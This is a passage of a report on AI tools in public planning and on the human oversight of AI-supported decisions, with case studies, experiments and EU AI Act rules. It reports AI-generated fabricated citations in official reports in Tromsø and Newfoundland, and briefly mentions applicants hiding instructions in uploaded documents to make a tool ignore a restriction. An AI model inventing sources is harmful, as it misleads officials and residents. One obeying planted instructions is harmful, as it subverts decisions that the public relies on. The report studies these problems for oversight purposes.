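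Leeds City Council has chosen a more limited design. Its tool, Xylo Core from Xylo AI, checks applications for missing documents, suggests relevant policies and site history, and drafts letters and parts of reports. The council states in its November 2025 public record of the tool that Xylo Core does not evaluate planning merits or recommend approval or refusal. Officers must deliberately accept each paragraph, and a log records what the tool supplied and what they kept. The council planned to begin with about ten officers, each handling one or two householder applications a week.

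Initial accuracy was 85% or more, according to the same record, and the target is at least 99%. This difference compounds because an application involves many suggestions. If a case needs ten and errors are independent, all ten will be right about 20% of the time at 85% accuracy and about 90% of the time at 99%. At 85%, an officer should therefore expect to correct something in most cases. Leeds also aims to cut the time from application to decision by 30%, but it lists more accurate decisions as an aim too.

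*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes an even narrower system, which four UK planning authorities began piloting in autumn 2025. It fills in details such as a document's title and date, finds personal information that the council must remove before publication, and locates features on drawings, such as the north arrow. It commits no output until an officer has approved it. Malmqvist and Barber call this "AI-in-the-loop" because the officer remains the main actor. They use "human-in-the-loop" for software that does the work and passes only the exceptions to a person.

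The test results come from a controlled trial on 440 documents, not from the live pilot. The median time per document fell from 65 to 35 seconds, and users accepted 92% of the suggestions. The software found 97% of names, 94% of addresses and 92% of signatures.

Those last figures show the limit of approval as a safeguard. The officer sees a list of the items the software found and confirms which ones to remove. This prevents the software from deleting something by mistake. But about eight in every 100 signatures are not on the list, and an officer who carefully reviews every listed item will still publish them. The authorities sensibly prioritise cases with uncertain model results for extra review, but this doesn't help with a signature that the model did not detect.

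| Tool | Recommends a decision? | What the officer approves | Published figure on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanAssist | Yes | The whole assessment, with the power to edit or overrule it | Over 70% of reports unchanged |
| Xylo Core | No | Each suggestion and each paragraph | Initial accuracy of at least 85% |
| Malmqvist and Barber's system | No | Each detail and each redaction | 92% of suggestions accepted in a controlled trial |

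Leaving out the recommendation removes the most obvious way to sway the officer, though the selection of policies can have a similar effect. If a draft cites the policy on protecting neighbours' light but not the one that supports larger family homes, refusal will seem natural. A recommendation also has a use for an overseer, since it can be compared with the officer's decision. If PlanAssist showed its recommendation only after the officer had recorded a first view, the council would learn how often the two differ, and could look at who was right. (The next section covers experiments on how people respond to such advice.)

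### PlanAI and the testing of consultation summaries

A consultation on a local plan, which sets the rules for development across a whole area, can bring in thousands of letters. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, which assigns each comment, or part of one, to a policy area and then produces summaries by chapter, policy or site.

In the first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). The team also compared the quality of the two sets of summaries. The ministry reports that PlanAI gave clear breakdowns of themes and patterns, but it does not report how many points either set missed.

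Five more authorities then tested PlanAI: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Liverpool City Region and Tameside. They supplied figures for how long earlier consultations had taken by hand, and their officers read the new summaries to check whether they captured the responses. The comparison with manual work was therefore clearest for time. An officer who reads a fluent summary first may not notice a point it leaves out. Some of the consultations were old, so the councils could also have compared PlanAI's output with summaries that officers had written before seeing it.

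MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that officers found PlanAI had matched some comments to the wrong policies in Greenwich, where overlapping policies made the task harder. They also found that some reports by theme did not at first distinguish between issues raised by many people and those raised by few. The pilot produced efficiency gains of around 90%, but removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool took some authorities two to three weeks.

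A summary that gives every issue a paragraph, whatever the number of responses, gives the issues equal weight, even though the ministry describes PlanAI's output as an impartial account that does not weight people's views. Counting responses is not enough either. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, notes that AI has made it easier to submit the same letter many times, and that one good point can matter more than a hundred poor ones. A summary should therefore give the number of responses on each issue and keep the unusual points.

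Greater Cambridge added a check that most document tools lack. When people submit a comment online, they see an instant summary of it and can amend it before it goes to the councils. The person who wrote the comment knows best what it was meant to say. This check doesn't show whether their point is still included after PlanAI combines thousands of comments, so officers still have to trace some of them through to the final report. In its latest plan consultation, Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of AI summaries. About 5% did, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

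A stronger test would be simple to run. Greenwich had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents. Two officers could each read the same random sample of 100 comments and list the points and relevant policies without seeing PlanAI's version. Comparing their lists would show how much people differ on the same task, and comparing both lists with PlanAI's would show whether PlanAI misses more than the officers do. The councils should keep the original comments in any case. Haycock describes guidance from September 2026 that requires an authority using AI to summarise responses to still give the originals to the Planning Inspectorate, the national body that decides planning appeals.

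### Invented sources in Tromsø and Newfoundland

An officer can check a summary against the letters it summarises, but a policy report may cite research that few readers will look up. In 2025, two public bodies learned that some of the research cited in their reports did not exist.

In March 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø was consulting residents on a plan to reorganise its schools and kindergartens that included closures. Journalists at the local newspaper *iTromsø* looked for the 18 sources cited in the supporting report and found that at least 11 did not exist. One was a book credited to a well-known education professor who had not written it. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI, its chief executive apologised, and it halted the consultation.

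In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year health workforce plan, for which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. In November, *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Some of the cited papers did not exist, and the plan credited real researchers with work they had not done. Deloitte replied that it had used AI to support a small number of citations, but not to write the report. It said it would correct the citations and that it stood by its recommendations.

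The recommendations may be sound, but if removing a citation changes nothing, as Deloitte's answer implies, then the citation was not the reason for the claim, and readers still need to know what was. Some of the false citations supported claims about cost-effectiveness, which a government might reasonably rely on when deciding how to spend money on recruitment.

In both places, journalists found the fabrications by looking up the references, which staff could have done before publication. Tromsø's residents learned of the problem while the school proposal was still open, but the health plan had been public for about six months before journalists found its fabrications.

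### A procedure for checking a draft

A reviewer can use the same four checks on a short assessment of a house extension and on a long public plan.

**The reviewer traces each claim to its source** by opening the cited document. Searching for the author's name isn't enough, because in both Tromsø and Newfoundland the invented works carried the names of real researchers. For the extension, the reviewer opens each policy, the neighbour's letter and the current drawings. Urbanist Architecture gives the example of an assessment that still discusses a window the applicant has removed in a revised design.

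**The reviewer should check that the source supports the claim.** Suppose the draft states that the extension complies with a policy on neighbours' light and cites the correct page. If the policy allows a two-storey extension only when it stays at least three metres from the boundary, and the couple's drawings show two metres, the conclusion is wrong even though the citation is genuine. This check takes longer than opening the document, so in a long report the reviewer should begin with the claims that would change the decision if they were false.

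**Omitted policies and objections.** The reviewer needs a list of relevant policies and objections that did not come from the draft. For the extension, an officer could list the site's restrictions from the council's own records, including the original tree order, and add the main points from the letters. Anything on this list that the draft does not mention needs an explanation. If the officer made the list from the tool's summary, the oak would be missing from both the list and the draft. A separate list also gives some protection if an applicant hides an instruction in an uploaded document telling the tool to ignore a restriction.

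A second officer should assess a random sample of the cases that the tool did not flag, including some it marked as simple. The officer works from the original documents without seeing the AI draft, then compares the two assessments. If 5% of the unflagged cases contained a serious omission, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. Detecting a 2% rate with the same confidence would take about 150 cases. The time officers spend on these checks should be subtracted from the time the tool saves.

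When the sample turns up a fault, the council should correct that report and look for the same fault in others. If the draft misread a policy on protected trees, for example, the council should search the audit trail for every other application to which the tool applied that policy, starting with those where building work has not begun.

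## What human reviewers catch and miss

Every check in the last section relies on an officer noticing a fault and acting on it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in hiring, lending, child welfare and criminal justice. Their results are mixed for recommendations that rest on a wrong fact or a poor prediction. They have much less evidence on recommendations that are correct by the tool's own score but wrong for the public.

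### Wrong facts, wrong predictions and wrong objectives

Suppose the invented energy agency's board receives Plan A, the plan that leaves nearly all of the region's unserved energy in one mountain valley. The recommendation could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Example | What a reviewer can compare it with | When it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The model rates the valley's existing line at 150 MW, but it can carry only 100 MW | The grid company's records | As soon as someone checks |
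| Wrong prediction | The model expects demand of 10 million MWh in 2035, but demand reaches 12 million | Other forecasts, and later the outcome | By 2035 |
| Wrong objective | The formula counts missing megawatt-hours but not who goes without them | The purpose set out in the law | Possibly never |

A wrong objective is the hardest of these errors to see, because Plan A is correct under that objective and nothing in the recommendation looks out of place. The results won't reveal the error either, since the agency's records will show an accurate forecast if 2,000 MWh go unserved as predicted. The board needs information from outside the system's output, such as a second plan, a map of outages by district or a letter from valley residents.

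A series of plans can also reveal the fault. One plan that leaves the valley short could be bad luck. But suppose the region has ten districts, and the valley has the worst shortage in five plans in a row. If every district were equally likely to come last each time, the chance of this would be 1 in 100,000. A board that adopts one plan every few years may never see such a pattern.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

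*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not flag a problem, as when a planning officer publishes a signature that the redaction software did not list.

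People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice after seeing a tool get something wrong, which can do as much damage. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If a doctor reviews 100 of its outputs, corrects five of the ten wrong ones, and wrongly overrides nine of the 90 right ones, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. With five errors corrected, she could wrongly override at most five right outputs without lowering accuracy.

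### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), the best-known critique of human oversight, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

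Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but typically to detain people the tool would have released. Explaining a recommendation can make things worse, because people may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation.

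He also makes the political objection that a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe, so an agency finds it easier to adopt, and the reviewer then takes the blame for the harm. Detroit's police chief had admitted that the department's face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, but when police arrested the wrong man after a faulty match, he blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

Green also considers tools that leave out something essential, which is the part of his argument closest to a misspecified objective. In simulated court decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people can do this without realising it. Green therefore concludes that, rather than ask an official to weigh what the tool omits, the agency should add the missing consideration to the algorithm, or stop using the algorithm if that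 isn't feasible. For the energy agency, this would mean adding outages by district to the model instead of relying on the board to remember the valley.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, accepts that operators can become complacent but argues that oversight can work and that the law should require tests of it. In-Mind agrees that there is limited evidence that oversight reduces risk, but notes that a reviewer can serve other purposes, such as giving people someone who can explain or change a decision. A reviewer can serve these purposes only if they understand the output and have the authority to alter it.

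Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that their reviewers can do the job. This demand is reasonable and would apply equally to a planning tool. He does not propose removing people from decisions, and he says it is an open question how much their reviews could improve with better design.

His argument is strongest for predictions. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. But a board member checking an objective does not have to calculate better than a solver to see that the law covers "every resident". She usually lacks information about how the plan affects residents, and once she has the map of outages, she is well placed to judge whether the plan is acceptable.

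### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments on whether people defer to advice because it comes from a machine. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

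The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, such as a low rating for a teacher from an ethnic minority. The source of the advice again made no significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

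These results are somewhat reassuring, but they do not establish that civil servants reliably reject bad advice. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so a person who trusted a wrong prediction equally from either source would show no automation bias.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a tool that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game, and the applicants' results affected what the professionals earned.

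The professionals worked under three conditions:

- 460 had no AI advice.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. Professionals in this group still followed the AI as readily as their colleagues followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

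Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can therefore ignore most of a tool's advice and still make choices that reflect its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues also write that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but they found that those preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it.

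This experiment comes closest to testing a misspecified objective. The generic AI predicted performance fairly well on the data used to build it, but it did not account for equal treatment. A warning and a full list of weights did not stop it from influencing the outcome. But the experiment also paid the professionals based on the applicants' performance, which was the same thing the AI predicted. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A planning reviewer whose manager judges her on cost and speed is in a similar position.

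The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the average is a poor guide to present performance. The experiments also measured success against a fixed standard, whereas in planning people often disagree about the standard.

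In-Mind reports that people find it harder to tell right outputs from wrong ones as AI systems improve. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola reports that people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is a reason to test for this effect but does not show how large it is. If he is right, reviewers will look more vigilant in a short pilot than they will be a year later.

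Workload is another problem. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded what people experienced, so they do not show which approach catches more errors.

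### Faulty risk scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a tool comes from an accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Staff decided which calls to investigate, but if the score for removal risk reached 18, an investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor approved dropping the case.

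A technical fault then fed some wrong data into the tool, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked wrongly. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When social workers then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Judging by these visits, and not by the score alone, staff had found families who needed help.

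The tool also seems to have been useful. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% after it, while the share of calls that staff investigated stayed at about 45%. Other changes could have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison and not a randomised trial.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result. Staff had heard the call themselves and could still look up the correct records, so the fault in the tool did not affect everything they saw. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

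The staff corrected wrong facts, and the researchers mostly judged them against the score the same model would have given with the right facts. This comparison can't show whether the model predicted the right thing. For example, if neighbours report poor families more often than rich ones for the same behaviour, a perfect prediction of future calls would still be a poor measure of danger to children. Staff who agreed with the recalculated score would have looked accurate even though their decisions repeated the bias in reporting.

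### Flint's lead pipes

Reviewers can also do harm by setting aside good advice. Flint, Michigan, had to replace the lead pipes connecting homes to its water mains, but its records did not reliably show which homes had them. Researchers built a model that estimated how likely each home was to have lead pipes, and the city used it to decide where to dig. According to Alexis Madrigal's 2019 *Atlantic* article, *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, crews found pipes that needed replacing at about 70% of the homes they checked in 2017. In 2018, under a new contractor, the city stopped following the model's recommendations, and the rate fell to about 15%.

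At those rates, 1,000 excavations would uncover 700 hazardous pipes in the first year and 150 in the second. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, because crews had already dealt with many of the homes most likely to have them. But a drop this large is strong evidence that the change delayed help for families who still had lead pipes.

The city had a reason to dig more widely, since residents objected when crews dug at a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. A family also benefits from learning that its pipe is copper, but the share of digs that find lead doesn't measure that benefit. Flint's officials were therefore partly pursuing a different objective. They could have served both aims by digging first at the homes most likely to have lead pipes and checking the rest later. An official who overrides a recommendation to serve another aim should state that aim and estimate what would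 be lost by pursuing it.

### How far the results apply to planning

These findings apply most directly to routine planning work. An officer who reviews house extensions handles many similar cases under time pressure, much like the staff of a welfare hotline. She can also read the original letters and drawings, as the Allegheny staff could look up the original records. If she saw that material only through a tool such as PlanAssist, she would lose the independent access that probably helped the Allegheny staff most.

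Several people review a national power plan over months, and outside experts may examine it too, which should help them catch factual errors. But nobody on the board can work out an alternative plan by hand, and the results arrive too late to teach reviewers much about their own mistakes. The staff who brief the board may also have built the model. Experiments on choices that take a minute cannot show whether these conditions make human review more or less reliable overall.

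None of the experiments above left a public aim out of a plan and measured whether reviewers noticed. The claim that boards overlook such omissions rests on reasoning, related experiments and cases such as Boston's school timetable. It is plausible, but nobody can reliably estimate how often boards miss them.

### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent framework, which treats oversight as work that an organisation has to divide among several people. The framework, developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Oversight counts as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an agency cannot meet the standard just by naming a reviewer.

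The framework separates the task that people do with the AI from the work of overseeing it. It then divides oversight into at least three layers. In the energy region, they might look like this:

| Layer | Who might do the work | What they would examine | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time oversight | The board and its advisers | One recommended plan | The plan |
| Systemic oversight | A group that compares plans over several years | Forecast errors, and which districts go short | The formula, the data or the way staff brief the board |
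| Compliance oversight | A legal officer | Whether the plan and the process meet legal duties | Any breach, before adoption |

The board can reject Plan A, but if the formula stays the same, the next search may well produce another plan that neglects the valley. Correcting the objective is a job for the people responsible for systemic oversight, who can see patterns across many decisions and have the authority to redesign the tool. An agency with only a final reviewer has nobody in this role.

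Faas and colleagues cite four conditions from earlier research that an overseer has to meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The energy board has the power to refuse Plan A, but it lacks the knowledge because it has no figures for each district. Such frameworks help find gaps like this before a decision, but they are proposals for organising the work whose value in planning still needs testing.

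### Designing a review

The findings suggest several changes to how a public body reviews recommendations. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record a judgement before they see the output | Tested: Green cites two studies in which such prompts improved joint decisions by people and algorithms |
| Reviewers have enough time | Indirect: De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance |
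| The agency plants errors to see whether reviewers find them | Not tested in these studies as a way to improve review, though the Allegheny fault worked like an accidental trial |
| The agency logs overrides and the reasons for them | Recommended by Green and by Gaudeul and colleagues, but not tested by them |
| A separate person reviews the objective | Not tested in any of these studies |

**Recording a judgement first** is easy for a house extension, where the officer can read the file and note a provisional decision. A board member can't sketch a power system in advance, but she can write down what an acceptable plan has to achieve, for example that no district should go short by more than 600 MWh a year. If she writes this after seeing Plan A, she may settle for whatever it delivers.

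Reviewers need enough time for the task. An agency can measure how long a careful review takes without the tool's summary and set workloads accordingly. Reviewers will not have those hours if the agency has already counted most of them as savings.

An agency can estimate what its reviewers miss by **planting errors** in draft assessments. Suppose it plants 20 errors in a batch, and the reviewers find 12 of them and six genuine ones. Their detection rate is 60%, which suggests that the batch contained about ten genuine errors and that about four remain. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. It also assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally hard to find. The agency should include a plan with a missing aim as well as wrong numbers, and must remove everything it planted before anyone makes a decision. It could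 repeat the exercise after a year to test whether vigilance declines, as Spatola warns.

An override log should contain the recommendation, the reviewer's first view, the final decision, the reason for any change and, later, the outcome. Its main use is to reveal faults in the tool. If reviewers override 20 recommendations and cite the same missing consideration for eight of them, the analysts should add it to the formula. The log can also expose reviewers' bias, for instance if they mostly override in favour of districts where they live. A target for the number of overrides would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

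The separate reviewer who checks the objective should start with the law and the list of affected groups, before reading the recommended plan, and look for anything that could get much worse without changing the score. She needs the authority to order a new model run and a manager who does not judge her by the plan's cost or how quickly the board adopts it. Because she will have her own preferences, she should report what the formula omits and let the board choose the weights.

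## Legal and administrative rules for public bodies that use AI

A public body can choose to adopt the review methods in the previous section, but several governments also require some oversight. Whether a duty applies can depend on the kind of software, the danger if it fails, or the decision it informs.

Suppose an energy ministry is choosing routes for new transmission lines. Its staff describe the task in ordinary language, a language model writes a capacity expansion model from their description, and a conventional solver finds the cheapest network. The language model then drafts a report, and the minister decides. Like Plan A, the cheapest network has no second line to a mountain valley, because the formula doesn't account for where outages occur. Whether anyone has a duty to look for that omission depends on the country and, in some places, on how the ministry built its model.

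### Whether a planning model is AI under EU law

The European Union's AI Act binds providers, who develop a system or have one developed under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A ministry can be both. The Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. That definition has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets it.

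A planning model may fall outside that definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes a passage that excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate well-established optimisation methods. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calls the guidelines unclear and points out that they exclude optimisation systems yet recognise that an AI system's own objective may be to optimise a cost function.

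The ministry's solver is therefore probably not AI under the Act, but the language model is. If the ministry bought a single product that takes a written brief and returns a network, the whole product would probably count as AI. If analysts had written the same equations by hand, the Act would probably not apply. The guidelines do not bind courts, which could classify these systems differently.

### The critical-infrastructure entry

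Most of the Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its second entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Commission set out how it reads this entry in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, identifies three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

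- The provider intends it as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed services.
- The authorities have designated the organisation that uses it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The ministry's model does not meet the first condition, because it chooses where to build lines and does not protect them. It probably does not meet the second either, because it plans a network for 2035 rather than operating one. The third depends on whether the ministry has been designated. McCann FitzGerald adds that the draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost, which fairly describes a capacity expansion model.

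None of the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a long-term planning model, but the electricity examples show how narrow the class is.

| Use of AI in electricity supply | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site's perimeter | High-risk |
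| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, with safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example in 15-minute intervals | Not high-risk |
| Warning a control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | Not high-risk |

Planning models could arguably count as safety components. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that a system can also qualify because of the consequences if it fails, even when nobody intended it to have a safety function. A bad network plan could leave the valley without heating in winter. But the Commission excludes the imbalance forecasts, which have a stronger case for inclusion. Although it accepts that a faulty forecast can affect grid stability and interrupt supply, it finds no direct link between the system and the potential harm. A network plan's link to harm is weaker still,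 because the plan has to pass through design, permits and construction before it can harm anyone.

The model is therefore very likely outside the high-risk class as the draft stands. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, had wanted a narrow class and asked the Commission to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, so the boundary of the class could still change. Having the minister make the final decision does not affect the classification, because the draft treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, not as a way to avoid it.

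The entry also poorly fits the problem of a misspecified objective. Recital 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, justifies the entry by citing the danger to life and health if these systems fail or malfunction, but the ministry's solver has not malfunctioned when it leaves out the valley's line.

### What Article 14 would require

If a court or the final guidelines did put the model in the high-risk class, Article 14 would apply. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In proportion to the risk, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

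- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These powers would let a ministry official reject the network but give her little reason to, because the output contains no anomaly and she could interpret it perfectly. Article 14 does not require the provider to show her a second plan or a map of outages, and a stop button is of little use for a model that finishes running months before the decision. The oversight must also address risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which would include long winter outages but probably not a route that spoils a landscape.

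The Act's documentation rules come closer to addressing the objective. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording of Annex IV, which requires a provider's technical file to cover "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. A reviewer could find the omission from a file that contained the formula C = B + R + V × U and the value of V. But a provider can meet this duty by accurately describing a bad objective. The separate duty to manage risks could prompt a provider to ask what the formula leaves out, though only where the omission threatens health, safety or rights.

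Many public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 exempts systems listed under critical infrastructure, so the ministry would not have to make this assessment even if its system were classified as high-risk.

It will also be hard to tell whether a public body has complied with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Harmonised technical standards were supposed to help, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

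### Application dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. It did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definition of an AI system, first prohibited practices, support for staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
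| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including Article 14 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system already in use by December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for a public authority must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An authority could therefore run such a system for more than two and a half years after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties.

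Two lighter duties already apply to the ministry's language model whatever its risk class, but neither requires anyone to examine the formula. The ministry must support its staff's AI literacy, though Legal 500 notes that the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. It must also disclose when AI generated text that it publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

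### The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why a formal right to override a system may achieve little, but does not interpret the law. It covers tools that only recommend a decision as well as tools that make one, with or without AI, and rejects twelve assumptions.

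| Subject | Assumptions the EDPS rejects |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It will hand over to a person in unusual cases. |
| People working with it | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The supervisor has real authority. People and machines work better together. The supervisor has workable means to override. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for a system's defects. |
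| The people | Supervisors know what to do. They are able to do it. Their intentions suit the role. |

Several of the paper's examples concern authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm based on schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements.

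Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) were responsible for checking automated debt notices. They were themselves working towards a misspecified objective, because management targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

The EDPS proposes that organisations give operators enough time for each review, show them past failures in training, and protect staff who override the system. It also recommends outside audits that check how often operators agree with the tool. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this could reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement.

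Another proposal is the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first one's decision or assesses the case separately. This can catch errors that one reviewer might overlook, but two reviewers who see only a summary of cost and total outages will both miss the problem in the valley. The EDPS also suggests inserting test cases to keep operators alert. Airport security already does this with software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images, and an agency could similarly plant errors to test its reviewers.

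The paper draws on legal scholar Johann Laux for a broader approach called institutionalised distrust, which designs oversight on the assumption that overseers may be wrong or biased. Its six principles include fixed terms or rotation for overseers, collective decisions and the right to challenge an institution in court. The principle of justification bears most directly on a system's objective. It says an organisation should have to report why it needs a system, what its goals are and what outcomes it expects. If a ministry had to publish its goals, the ministry or somebody in the valley might notice that "every resident" had been dropped.

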